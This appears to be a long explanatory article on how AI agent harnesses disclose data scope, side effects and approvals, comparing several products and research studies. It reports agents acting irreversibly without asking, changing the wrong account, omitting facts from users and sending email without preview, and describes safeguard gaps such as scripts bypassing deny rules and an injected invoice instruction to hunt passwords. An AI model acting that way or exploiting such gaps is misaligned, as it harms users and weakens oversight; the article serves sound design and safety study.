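Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* now describes the automated review openly. Users can choose among three modes. In Manual mode, Claude asks before it uses a tool marked "Needs approval". In Auto mode, it uses the tool without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky. In Skip mode, it neither asks nor runs the check. Users who want to decide for themselves can choose Manual, which answers the researchers' main complaint if it works as described.

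The "Needs approval" label is still confusing, because in Auto mode a tool with that label usually doesn't need the user's approval. This affects many people, because Anthropic announced in October that Auto would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans, according to an update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Email shows why the default matters. When Claude gained the ability to send messages through Gmail in August, 9to5Google quoted an Anthropic support page promising that Claude would ask before sending each one by default. But a new session in Auto mode can send a message without asking, even if the email-sending tool is still set to "Needs approval". Anthropic recommends monitoring such tasks closely or switching to Manual, but a user who remembers the August promise has no reason to look for that setting.

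Anthropic is gradually introducing an "Always ask" setting for individual tools, which should help and applies in all three modes. However, Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking, and choosing "Always allow" once, even on a phone, overrides the setting. Anthropic also says only that Claude "is built to ask", which is weaker than a guarantee that the harness will block the call until the user answers.

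Neither *Get started with Claude Cowork* nor Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains how to disconnect a folder. Deleting an old task might end the folder access that came with it, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does. Users can disconnect services such as Gmail in the settings, according to Anthropic.

When Cowork launched in January 2026, it worked in an isolated environment on the user's own computer, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. It now works on Anthropic's servers and reaches connected folders through the desktop app. On Pro and Max plans, this applies to new tasks since 6 October. Anthropic says its servers process any local files Claude opens in these sessions. When a product shows users which files an agent can open, it should therefore also show where the agent will process them.

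The findings on OpenAI's products may be out of date too. Anthropic noted in August that OpenAI had just released a new version of Codex's automated review.

### Plans before the task, prompts during it

Among these products, Claude Code's plan mode, in which Claude explores the project before editing it, comes closest to a general disclosure before a task. Anthropic says the user can open the plan in a text editor and change it before Claude continues. This is more useful than a yes-or-no choice because a programmer who objects only to a change to the customer database can delete that step and keep the rest.

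Deleting a step from the plan doesn't remove the tool Claude would have used for it, because the plan is an instruction to the model and the harness doesn't enforce each line as a limit. Claude may also leave out the cost, since the plan is free text.

When users approve the plan, they also choose how closely to supervise the work. They can review each edit, let Claude edit files without asking, or start in Auto mode. A user who thinks they are only agreeing to the steps may also be turning off most of the later approval prompts.

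Users seem to take plans seriously, and they are clearly willing to push back when they see a whole task at once. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because asking for a small improvement to a plan may count as rejecting it, while most prompts concern routine commands.

Anthropic has also tried plans in its browser extension, Claude in Chrome. A November 2025 feature, "Follow a plan", let users approve a plan once, after which Claude worked within it until the task was done. According to Anthropic, the extension now has the same three modes as Cowork, and Auto is the default in its Cowork side panel. In the workplace chat app Slack, Claude asks for permission when a task first needs one of the user's own connected services, and only that user sees the request. If they choose "Allow", Claude uses the services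 as needed and checks again before posting anything that looks sensitive, Anthropic says. This is a compromise between approving a whole plan and approving every action, but the request may come after the task has begun.

The database company Snowflake relies more on individual prompts in its agent CoCo. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, CoCo asks before tool calls that could have side effects when it is in its default mode. The user can reject the call or allow it once, for the rest of the chat or permanently. For database commands, an approval covers only the exact text the user saw. If someone has let CoCo delete rows from a test table, it has to ask again before deleting rows from the customer table.

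A plan can't show the exact command, because the agent hasn't written it yet. Even the exact command may not reveal what it will do. It may call a stored procedure, which is a small program kept in the database. Snowflake warns that its agent, CoCo, can't always tell what such a procedure does, so CoCo may ask again about these calls even after the user has chosen "Always allow".

CoCo users can also erase all their remembered approvals with one command. Michael and Roesner couldn't find a similar control for folders in Cowork. But CoCo's approval mode applies to the whole computer, so a user who turns off prompts for a harmless experiment also turns them off in every other chat and project.

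Prompts are also a problem when nobody is there to answer them. Snowflake still recommends the default mode for overnight work, because a stuck task does less damage than one that runs out of control. It suggests running a new automation once by hand and approving the tools it needs, so that later runs can continue without asking. This trial run shows the user what the agent actually does, which no plan can. But the trial has real effects, and the agent may act differently the next night if the data have changed.

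## What will the agent work on, and what else can it read?

The data in scope can be hard to specify even when the user has just named them, because "my project" or "my inbox" can refer to several sets of data, and any of them can change while the user is reading the disclosure. An agent can also usually read far more data than the task needs, and its documentation doesn't always make that obvious.

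### Which version of the project?

Suppose the programmer with the web shop asks an agent to fix the discount rule "in my project". A Git commit never changes, but a branch is a name for the latest commit in a line of work. When a colleague adds a commit, the name moves to the new one, so "the checkout branch" can refer to different code at 10:00 and at 10:05.

The programmer's laptop also holds *uncommitted changes*, which are edits that the programmer has saved to disk but not yet put into a commit. Some of them may be in new files that Git doesn't track at all. Four versions of the file `discount.py` might exist at the same moment:

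| What "my project" could mean | Discount in `discount.py` |
|---|---|
| The latest commit on the shared default branch | 10% |
| The latest commit on the programmer's own branch | 12% |
| That branch plus the uncommitted changes | 15% |
| The text in the open editor window, not yet saved | 20% |

An agent that starts from the first version will repair code that the programmer has already replaced. The file name in the disclosure would be the same in all four cases, so it can't reveal the mistake. A better line gives the branch, the commit and the treatment of uncommitted changes:

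> Works on: Branch checkout at commit 4f2a91c, plus your uncommitted changes to 3 files.<br>
> Leaves out: 1 new file that Git does not track (vouchers.py).

Git calculates a commit's identifier from the files and their history, so the same identifier always refers to the same code. Uncommitted changes have no identifier, but the harness can give them one by running `git stash create`. This command stores edits to tracked files as a commit without moving the branch or changing the files on disk.

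### Data that change while the user reads

Colleagues may edit an online budget during the 30 seconds its owner spends reading the disclosure. A formula that fetches exchange rates can change the total even if nobody edits the spreadsheet. Most online spreadsheets keep a version history, so the harness can at least name a version, such as "the sheet Budget 2027, as of 14:02". If the task depends on live figures, the harness has to store the values as well as the formulas.

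A mailbox is harder because it has no version that a user would recognise. "Delete my unread newsletters" is a rule for choosing messages, and the messages that fit it keep changing. Say 84 messages fit the rule when the harness prepares the disclosure. Then two more arrive, and the user opens one of the 84 on a phone. If the agent applies the rule again when it starts, it will delete 85 messages, including two that weren't there when the user agreed. If it works through the original list, it will delete the newsletter the user has just opened and may want to keep. The cautious choice is to delete only the 83 messages that were on the list and still fit the rule.

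A fixed list would be useless for a recurring task, such as filing new invoices every night. The user has to approve a rule instead, and the disclosure should make clear that the rule will also apply to messages nobody has seen yet.

### Binding an approval to a version

A lecture for programmers, UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, shows in code how to tie an approval to an exact state of the data. For the data in scope, the procedure has six steps:

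1. The harness takes a snapshot. It records the files, or the list of messages, as they are at one moment.
2. It computes a *digest*, a short fingerprint that a standard formula derives from the data. The common formula SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different result. For a folder, the harness can compute a digest of each file, list the file names with their digests, and then compute the digest of that list.
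3. It shows the user the scope in words, such as "43 files in Invoices, as saved at 09:12". The digest stays in the background because it would mean nothing to most people.
4. It records the approval together with the digest, the user's identity, an expiry time and a random number that it will accept only once. UT Austin's example expires after 15 minutes. The one-time number, or *nonce*, stops the same approval from working twice and, say, sending an email a second time.
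5. Just before acting, it computes the digest again and compares the two.
6. If they differ, it discards the old approval, prepares a new disclosure and asks again.

In the UT Austin lecture, an approval covers one exact action, never a goal. A disclosure shown before the task starts can't be that strict. When the business owner presses Start, the approval can cover only the version of the data and the limits, such as the only permitted recipient. The finished email needs a second approval, with a digest of its text, attachment and recipient.

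One of the lecture's exercises shows why the digest has to include the contents. A course tool is ready to publish grades for 120 students, and one score changes after a person approves the release. The course, assignment, student list and count of 120 stay the same, so of the items that describe the data, only the digest of the score file differs. A count helps a person notice that they have chosen the wrong folder, but it stays the same when only a score changes.

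### One corrected invoice

In the invoice task, the harness takes its snapshot at 09:12 and the owner approves the task at 09:14. Another task is still running, so this one has to wait. At 09:17 the bookkeeper corrects an invoice from $1,840 to $1,480 and saves it. The harness is ready at 09:20 and computes the digests again. The digest of the folder no longer matches. Because the harness also stored a digest for each file, it can name the one that changed:

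> One file has changed since you approved this task: invoice-0317.docx, saved at 09:17.<br>
> Use the new version / Use the version from 09:12 / Cancel the task

The second option is available only if the harness kept a copy, because nobody can rebuild a file from its digest.

Comparing digests can't distinguish a corrected total from an accidentally deleted page, so the harness has to ask, even though the owner will probably choose the new version and may find the question pedantic. The harness can avoid some needless questions by ignoring files outside the scope and by leaving details such as the time of the last save out of the digest, so that saving a file without changing it doesn't prompt a question. If the owner is away, the task has to wait, since UT Austin warns programmers never to treat a person's absence as permission.

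The agent's own work complicates the check, because renaming the first invoice changes the folder's digest. The harness therefore has to update its list after each change the agent makes, and check each file just before the agent reads or edits it. Even then, someone could save the file between the check and the edit. The harness can close this gap by letting the agent work on a copy. Some storage services can also accept an edit only if the file is still the expected version. Git does something similar when it rejects an ordinary push to a branch that has commits the pusher doesn't have.

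Claude Code has a narrower check of this kind. According to Anthropic, when one of its tools opens a file, Claude Code confirms that the path still leads to the place it approved. This protects the user if someone has redirected the path to another file, but it wouldn't detect a new version of the file in the same place.

### Four sets of data

Fixing the version protects the user from work on the wrong data, but the agent may still be able to read the rest of the disk. It helps to separate four sets of data, which are easy to confuse:

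| Set | In the invoice task | When the harness can know it |
|---|---|---|
| What the task needs | The 43 invoices and the accountant's address | Roughly, before the start |
| What the agent can reach | Everything in Documents, including Bank and Medical, and all contacts | Before the start |
| What the agent opens | The invoices, the contacts and one bank statement, because an invoice gives no amount | During the task |
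| What leaves the computer | The text of the opened files, which goes to the company that runs the model, and the totals, which go to the accountant | The likely recipients before the start, the exact contents later |

With many agents, opening a file means sending its text to another company. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI's Codex runs on the developer's laptop while its model runs in the cloud. By default, the commands Codex runs have no internet access, but Codex itself still sends the model whatever text it needs to work on. A user who reads "no internet access" could reasonably but wrongly conclude that their files stay on the laptop.

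More or less data can also leave the user's computer than the agent opens. A script running on the laptop can add up the 43 amounts and give the model only the total. A cloud review can upload years of project history that the agents never open.

A disclosure that named only the data the task needs could be accurate and still mislead. If it said "This task uses your Invoices folder", the owner would probably assume that the agent can't open the Medical folder, even if it can. The disclosure also describes only what happens if nothing goes wrong. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to look for passwords, the agent might search any file it can open. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, note that agents often get unrestricted access to the data and tools around them, including some the request doesn't call for.

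### What three coding agents can read by default

Anthropic says that in Manual mode, Claude Code has to ask before its file tools read anything outside the folder where the user started it. In Auto mode, now the default in the terminal, it offers to block such reads the first time Claude makes one. The offer is useful, but it appears only after the task has started.

Files such as `.env`, which often hold passwords and access keys, are a good test of these defaults because they usually sit inside the project. Claude Code treats them like any other file unless the user adds a rule that denies access. Such a rule blocks the file tools and common commands such as `cat`, which displays a file. It doesn't stop a search through the whole folder or a script that opens the file itself. (A second lecture, UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, still lists `cat` as a way around the rule, which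 Anthropic's current documentation contradicts.)

To stop scripts as well, users can turn on Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in the sandbox can still read the entire computer by default, except for certain denied folders. Users can block their home folder and allow only the project within it, but Anthropic warns that these sandbox settings don't apply to Claude's built-in Read tool. A rule that denies reading is more thorough because Claude Code applies it to both the file tools and the sandbox. The University of Vermont points out that users can't override such a rule if an administrator has set it, although they can widen the sandbox's read access themselves.

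Codex can read even more by default. Wiesen says it can "read files almost anywhere" but write only in the workspace, the folder where the user runs it. On Windows, the sandbox runs commands under separate user accounts. These accounts normally couldn't open the user's personal folder, so OpenAI's setup program gives them permission to read it.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* is less clear about this. OpenAI writes that the sandbox limits what Codex can touch, "typically to the current workspace", and that the command `/status` shows which folders the workspace includes. A careful user could check that list, see one project folder and wrongly conclude that Codex can't read anything else. For folders without version control, such as the invoices, Codex recommends its "read-only" mode. This mode prevents Codex from changing files, but OpenAI's description doesn't suggest that Codex can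 read fewer of them.

Codex users can narrow this access with permission profiles, which are still in beta. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example that makes the whole disk unreadable except for the workspace and the system files that common tools need. A separate rule can block `.env` files. But Codex ignores the new profile if any configuration file it loads still contains an older sandbox setting, so a user could write a correct rule for `.env` and still leave the file readable. Codex's cloud version is safer with passwords and keys that users store in its settings, because it makes them available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts.

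Mistral AI's Vibe Code has more cautious defaults. It asks before reading outside the working folder, according to the company's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*. It also asks before reading `.env` files, even if the user has set the reading tool to "always". Neither protection applies to paths the user has put on an allowlist. For shell commands, Vibe checks only the paths written in the command, so a script that builds a path itself can avoid the check.

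| | Claude Code | Codex | Vibe Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files outside the working folder | Manual mode asks; Auto mode offers a block at the first such read | Almost all readable | Asks |
| `.env` in the project | Readable unless a rule denies it | Readable unless a profile denies it | Asks |
| A gap in the protection | Scripts can avoid a deny rule if the sandbox is off | An old setting can disable the profile | Scripts can build a path that Vibe doesn't check |

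For most users, Vibe's treatment of `.env` is the best of the three. Few tasks require a password file, so the question will seldom interrupt anyone, and an unexpected answer could be harmful. Under all three defaults, users get no short summary of what the agent can access before a task starts. They have to work it out from the mode, the rules, the sandbox and sometimes an old configuration file.

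### How people decide what to share

Wu and colleagues studied what people do when an assistant asks for their data. They had 205 people in the US train an imaginary personal assistant on a website. Participants first chose which tools and data the assistant would need for five requests. For 20 others, they then chose one of four data-sharing options: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share. The scenarios came from a pool of 65 and covered eight areas of life, including travel, health and finance. In five of the 20, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need, and the researchers had warned participants that this could happen.

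Participants' willingness to share varied widely by area of life. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. Their choices also varied within a single area. For travel, they gave permanent access to a calendar in 43.9% of cases and to a cloud drive in 17.8%, because the drive held documents such as passport scans. People who used AI more were more willing to share, while older participants were less likely to give permanent permission.

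Participants often based their choices more on how sensitive the data was than on whether the task required it. They withheld passport information in 54.0% of cases and a child's name in 65.1%, though the assistant often needed such data. They shared data that looked harmless much more freely, such as the name of a work chat space, which they shared unnecessarily in 88.9% of cases, perhaps because they weren't sure whether the assistant needed it. No participant shared everything the task required and nothing else.

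Participants shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they thought the data were necessary. When they recognised the data as unnecessary, they refused 62.5% of the time. A disclosure that separates the data a task needs from the other data the agent can access might therefore prevent some oversharing. The study doesn't prove this, because people who recognised the unnecessary data may have been more careful anyway. Even among them, more than a third of answers allowed the sharing.

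### Predicting the answers

Wu and colleagues then tested whether software could answer for the user. Their system gave a language model some facts about each person and that person's earlier decisions, along with predictions from a second model that looked for people with similar preferences. The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the more than half of cases in which participants wanted to be asked again. Of the remaining 7,563 decisions, 69.3% were permissions, so a program that always said yes would have been 69.3% accurate. The system was only 66.9% accurate without any earlier decisions from the user, and 77.7% accurate with decisions on one to four requests.

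The errors also fell where they matter most. The system was right about hobbies every time but about payment details only 59.1% of the time, mainly because it refused too often. Across all data, it would have shared 15.2% of the items that users never wanted to share. When it answered only if it was confident, it reached 94.4% accuracy but covered just 25.9% of requests.

These predictions are good enough to draft the access settings. A harness could show "Medical: closed" and "Invoices: open" before the task and let the owner correct them. But the predictions are too unreliable to replace the owner's decision about a bank account, especially since the participants were deciding about imaginary data and had nothing to lose.

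### Asking about one file and one recipient

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* presents GAAP, a system that requests the user's permission for the fourth set, the data that leave. Suppose an agent has to read a file of reviews and email the scores to someone. Without information about the tools, GAAP would have to request permission to share all files with everyone the email service can reach, which no sensible person would grant. GAAP therefore uses short descriptions of each tool, which specify that a file's path identifies its contents and that the "to" field of an email identifies the recipient. With these descriptions, it can request permission to share one file with one address instead.

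GAAP can name the file because it labels private data when the agent retrieves it and tracks the labels through every later step. If the agent copies a balance from a bank statement into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet gets the statement's label too. GAAP also logs what each service has received. Suppose an airline has the user's passport number and later returns a booking confirmation. If the agent tries to forward the confirmation to a friend, GAAP treats it as if it might contain the passport number.

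GAAP also protects the user's data from the company that runs the model. The agent can write a plan that uses the user's date of birth without the model receiving the date, which ordinary software inserts later. If the model has to read the data, GAAP asks the user for permission first. This approach is much more honest about what reaches the cloud than a line such as "no internet access".

The drawback is that users have to answer more questions. GAAP stores each answer with the data item and recipient it covers, so it needn't ask the same thing twice. In a test with 100 tasks, this reduced the average from 3.8 questions per task to 1.5, and cut the questions for one task from 57 to seven. The reduction might be smaller in everyday use, since 80 of the 100 tasks were variations on the other 20 and so tended to involve the same data and recipients. GAAP was also slow, averaging 188 seconds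 per task in two standard sets of tests, compared with 28 seconds for an agent without its protections.

Before the next task, the harness could also use GAAP's stored answers to show the business owner that invoices may go to the accountant and the model's provider, and that nobody has yet decided where bank statements may go.

### A full list or folders with exceptions?

A full list of the files the agent will work on is worth providing. The owner can open a list of 43 invoices, notice one from last year and remove it. A full list of the files the agent can read would be exact but useless. If Documents held 20,000 files, reading their names at five a second would take more than an hour. Names like `scan0043.pdf` wouldn't help much, and the list would be out of date as soon as someone saved a new file.

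A folder name is short and stays correct when new files arrive, but people forget what is inside. "Documents" may not remind the owner of the medical letters they scanned three years ago. The disclosure should therefore name the subfolders that would worry the owner most. The study by Wu and colleagues suggests starting with money, passwords and identity documents.

Exceptions can be misleading too. A rule that blocks `.env` won't block a file called `passwords.txt`. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user can limit how many levels of folders it searches. A password file below that level could remain readable. Products also interpret exceptions differently. If a user blocks Documents but allows Documents/Invoices, Codex follows the narrower rule and can read the invoices, while Claude can't because Claude Code's permission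 rules always give priority to the block.

An entry in a folder can also link to something outside it. UT Austin gives the example of a project entry called `latest` that links to a payroll folder elsewhere. Claude Code checks both the link and its destination. A disclosure should therefore show which files the agent can read after all the rules and links are applied, not just repeat the rules. The harness could verify the disclosure by trying to open a harmless test file in Medical with each of the agent's tools.

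Reducing the reach is better than describing it well. For the invoice task, the harness could open only the Invoices folder and the accountant's entry in the contacts. The agent would then have to stop when it found the invoice without an amount and ask for the bank statement by name. That costs the owner one question, but it keeps the disclosure short:

> Works on: The 43 files in Documents/Invoices, as saved at 09:12. Show list.<br>
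> Can also read: Your accountant's entry in Contacts. The agent cannot open any of your other files, including Bank and Medical.<br>
> Leaves this computer: The text of any file the agent opens goes to the company that runs the model. The totals go to your accountant.<br>
> If it needs another file: The agent will ask you and name the file.

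## What may the agent change, send or create?

Most useful tasks change something. In the invoice task, the agent renames 43 files, creates a spreadsheet and sends an email. The owner asked for all of this but still needs to know which files it will rename, where it will save the spreadsheet and who will receive the email.

### Six kinds of side effect

It is easiest to sort side effects by what they touch:

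| What the effect touches | Example | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Local files | Renaming invoices | The folder, the number of files, and whether the agent creates, edits, moves or deletes them |
| Shared records | Correcting a customer's address in the company database | The record, the old and new values, and who else will see the change |
| Messages to people | Emailing the accountant | The recipients, the text, the attachments and the sender's account |
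| Money | Booking a hotel | The payee, the total price, the card, and whether the payment repeats |
| Permissions | Sharing a folder by link | Who gains access to what, whether they can edit it, and until when |
| Further agents | Giving parts of the research to three other agents | How many there are, what they can read and do, and whether they share one set of limits |

One action can have several of these effects. If an agent moves a meeting with 12 invitees in a shared calendar, it changes a record, and many calendar programs also email all 12 people. A disclosure that listed only "1 calendar event" would leave out those emails. The harness should therefore list the effects as well as the tools the agent will use.

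Permissions are easy to overlook because nothing visibly changes. If the agent shares the invoices with the accountant through a link that works for anyone who has it, anyone who is forwarded the link can open them too, perhaps months later.

If the agent creates further agents, the main risk is that the limits multiply. OpenAI's Model Spec requires those agents to stay within the original scope, but a harness could still apply a $2 cap to each of three agents separately, so a user who agreed to $2 might pay $6.

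### What users objected to

The July 2026 study by Pochampally and colleagues suggests that effects on other people should be shown most prominently. After each task, the 20 students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted OpenClaw to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for the email to the professor, which OpenClaw sent without a preview, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. Trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10, although most students thought its text was adequate or good.

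The students reacted more mildly to the unexpected schedule file. One of the eight who were surprised complained that OpenClaw had "failed to mention" it, but the average wish for approval was only 2.55 in that task, compared with 2.85 in the search where the agent read unrelated financial documents. These students seem to have wanted to know about the file and the reading without having to approve them, and a line in a disclosure would tell them.

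The students wanted approval least, at 2.40, when the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. The researchers had designed this as the highest-stakes task, but the agent only recommended a file, and the student could check it before acting. The researchers suspect the email stood out because it was both irreversible and visible to someone else. They can't separate these two causes, since the tasks also differed in other ways and every student did them in the same order.

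*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides larger but rougher evidence from Reddit. The researchers had an AI model classify 73,093 posts by OpenClaw users. The agent satisfied what the writer cared about in 67.7% of posts about how well it did the task, but in only 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. People rarely post about a risk that didn't bother them, so the second figure was bound to be low. Still, doing the task well clearly wasn't enough to satisfy these users.

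### Asking the tools

The harness can try to get information about side effects from the tools. Many harnesses get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools such as "search emails" or "delete record", and the harness passes the model's calls to it.

The server's author can add *annotations* to each tool. Four of them describe its behaviour, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog lists the value that applies when the author leaves one out:

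| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite data; if false, it only adds | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with people or systems outside a closed environment | True |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that can destroy data, reach the outside world and do more damage if the harness calls it twice. For example, if the harness calls a payment tool and the connection fails before a reply arrives, a second call might pay the same invoice again.

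All four annotations are only hints. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, requires a harness to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A dishonest author could label a tool read-only even though it deletes files.

Honest developers make mistakes too, for instance when they change the code and forget to update the description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI-based checker to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them, and 9.93% didn't match. Most of the mismatches concerned the tool's purpose, often because the description overstated what the tool did. Side effects can also be hidden. In the paper's example, a weather tool also stores the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

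Users learn little from even an accurate annotation, because it describes the tool rather than the particular call. A tool for deleting emails has the same `destructiveHint` whether the agent deletes one draft or 4,000 messages. None of the four hints covers the amount of money involved, the recipient or who gains access.

Some side effects also don't fit the distinction between destroying and adding. An email tool adds a message and deletes nothing, so its author could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false. A harness that required confirmation only for destructive tools would then send an email without asking the user, as OpenClaw did with the email to the professor.

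Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from public servers in July 2026 to measure how often the hints are used. About 74% of the tools had at least one hint, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint on all of them. Without that publisher, the share fell to 52.8%. Only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful `destructiveHint`, because the others either lacked it or were also labelled read-only.

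Most harnesses don't use the hint that a tool is destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits to see how they handle an ordinary MCP tool call by default. Seven ask the user to approve the call, and 32 have no approval step. Labelling a tool as destructive made no difference in any of these 39.

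The servers rarely require confirmation either. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools, which they define to include tools that send messages or move money, have no confirmation step on the server. One developer of a server for a mapping program had turned confirmation off by default, believing that the harness would handle it.

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the 25 applications in their sample asked for approval before using any tool without a "safe" label. Across all pairs of an application and a destructive tool, the share that ran without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But the applications would also ask in 82.6% of pairs with non-destructive tools, up from 32.5%. This caution is more practical in a disclosure than in a permission prompt, because a false alarm adds one line to read instead of interrupting the user.

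### Calculating the effects with a dry run

A *dry run* works out what an action would do without carrying it out. For example, programmers use Terraform to manage servers and other cloud resources by writing down which resources should exist. The command `terraform plan` compares that description with what exists now and lists the differences, ending with a line such as "Plan: 2 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy."

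Terraform can list its planned changes before making them, which can reveal effects that nobody asked for. For example, some settings can't be changed on an existing server, so the plan shows that Terraform will destroy the server and create a new one. Terraform can also save the plan and later carry out exactly those steps. For details that don't exist yet, such as the new server's address, it prints "known after apply" instead of a guess.

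An agent has no list of desired results to compare with the present state, but the harness can produce one by letting the agent work on a copy. For the invoice task, this could take five steps:

1. The harness copies the Invoices folder and replaces the email tool with an outbox that stores messages without sending them.
2. The agent does the whole task in the copy.
3. The harness compares the copy with the original. It finds 43 new file names, one new spreadsheet and one email in the outbox.
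4. The owner reads this list, opens the email and removes anything unwanted.
5. The harness applies the stored changes and sends the stored email. It doesn't run the agent again, since a second run might differ.

*Cordon* (2026) presents a system based on a similar idea. It gathers a task's local changes and pending effects into one unit before any of them becomes irreversible.

The comparison in step 3 has to use the actual files, because an edit can land in the wrong place without causing an error. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 640 code edits. When the text had shifted by one line, edits that gave their position by line number damaged 99.1% of the files. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time. An agent could mistakenly report that it had corrected the discount rule after overwriting the line below it.

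The owner pays for a dry run like this before seeing the list, and by then the agent has already read the files, as in Claude Code's plan mode. Before the dry run starts, the owner therefore still has to be told the cost and which data the agent can read.

The harness also can't copy outside systems, such as an airline's or a bank's, the way it can copy a folder. If the next step depends on the accountant's reply, the dry run has to end there, because the outbox can't supply one. The real files can also change before the owner approves the list, so the harness has to check for this, as it would with any other approval.

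Some outside services could help by offering a binding quote or a preview. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, the agent cancels the hotel, and the user is left with a non-refundable flight. Two quotes would have shown the €1,600 total before the agent bought anything. But MCP's annotations can't indicate that a tool offers a quote or a dry run, so the harness would have to learn this separately for each tool.

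### Asking the model to predict

The model can also predict the side effects from its plan. This works with any tool, including a website whose owner has not declared any side effects. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a web agent that, before clicking "Purchase", uses software to predict the page that would follow. If the predicted page shows an unexpected charge, the agent can change its plan before clicking the button on the real site.

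The imagined page may differ from the real one, and a correct forecast doesn't help if the agent ignores it. In one set-up in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), the agent decides whether to request a forecast and may go ahead regardless of the result. In another, a guard checks the proposed action before the agent can carry it out.

A prediction also depends on what the model has seen so far. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* by giving 36 AI models 16 requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", with 80 runs per model for each condition. The agent could search the records, open one and take one irreversible action. When two reservations matched the name, the agent couldn't know which one the user meant, so acting without asking was always wrong. The researchers varied how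 much of the second reservation the search revealed. They also tested three newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier models acted | 3 newer models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

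The newer models always opened the second record, and then never acted, when the search showed them the count. But when the search gave no sign of a second record, they acted almost every time, since they had no reason to suspect one. Better models can't fix this unless the search tool shows that its answer is incomplete.

The earlier models often failed even when they had the information. Most could report the number of records correctly when the researchers asked separately, yet most of those models still acted in at least a quarter of the runs. Adding an instruction to do only what the user's words authorised reduced how often the models acted from 54% to 9%, but it also made them act less often when there was only one record and no reason to hesitate.

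Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the agents told the user about the second record. They gave 13 of the earlier models a version of the task in which the action could be undone, so an agent could act first and mention the record afterwards. Twelve acted despite the count, and 11 of those told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

The researchers then used a standard test of shop assistants, in which an AI model plays the customer. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the shop's search tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed that person's account in 25.8% of conversations. In 18.1%, they did so without questioning whether it was the right account. Two newer models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

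A small change to the search tool solved the problem. The tool asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. No agent then changed the wrong account, and the agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name. The fix assumes that the customer knows the street and answers truthfully. In the original test, a disclosure that named only "Yara Muller's account" would have looked correct to the user even if the agent had opened the other Yara Muller's account. The disclosure would need a detail that distinguishes the two, such as the street or the last order.

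### Who should write the description?

The model can explain in ordinary language why it is calling a tool, and the harness has the exact tool name and inputs. *Tools* recommends that harnesses show these inputs to the user before the call runs, partly to prevent accidental data leaks. But an input such as `order_id: 2575533` means nothing to most people, so developers may be tempted to let the model write the whole description.

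The shop agent that didn't tell its customer it could cancel only the whole order was one of many cases in *Thinking Is Not Telling*. The researchers tested customer service agents for a shop and an airline, with an AI model as the customer, and made the agents write private notes before each step. They matched each of 214 failed conversations with a successful one about the same task, in which the agent had written no such notes. Then they compared what the two agents had told the customer just before the first change to the records.

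The failed agents had most often left out a correction of something the customer wrongly believed (for example, that an order was cancelled when the shop had already delivered it) or a rule that limited what the customer could do.

To test whether these omissions mattered, the researchers added the missing information to the agent's message and let the conversation continue. This corrected the agent's first wrong change in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they only made the message longer and 6.5% when they added material from the agent's private notes. The share of conversations that ended successfully barely differed, at 20.3% with the missing information and 19.0% with the longer message. Missing information therefore explains some of the failures, but probably not most.

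The researchers also tried instructing agents to tell customers about relevant facts, rules, options and consequences before asking for a decision. Among agents that had to write private notes, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 52.3% to 57.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59.2% to 62.6%. Without the notes, GPT-4o gained about three points and DeepSeek-V3.1 almost nothing. An instruction that helps in a few cases out of a hundred doesn't reliably ensure that users hear about an irreversible step, though both models are now old and newer ones may disclose more.

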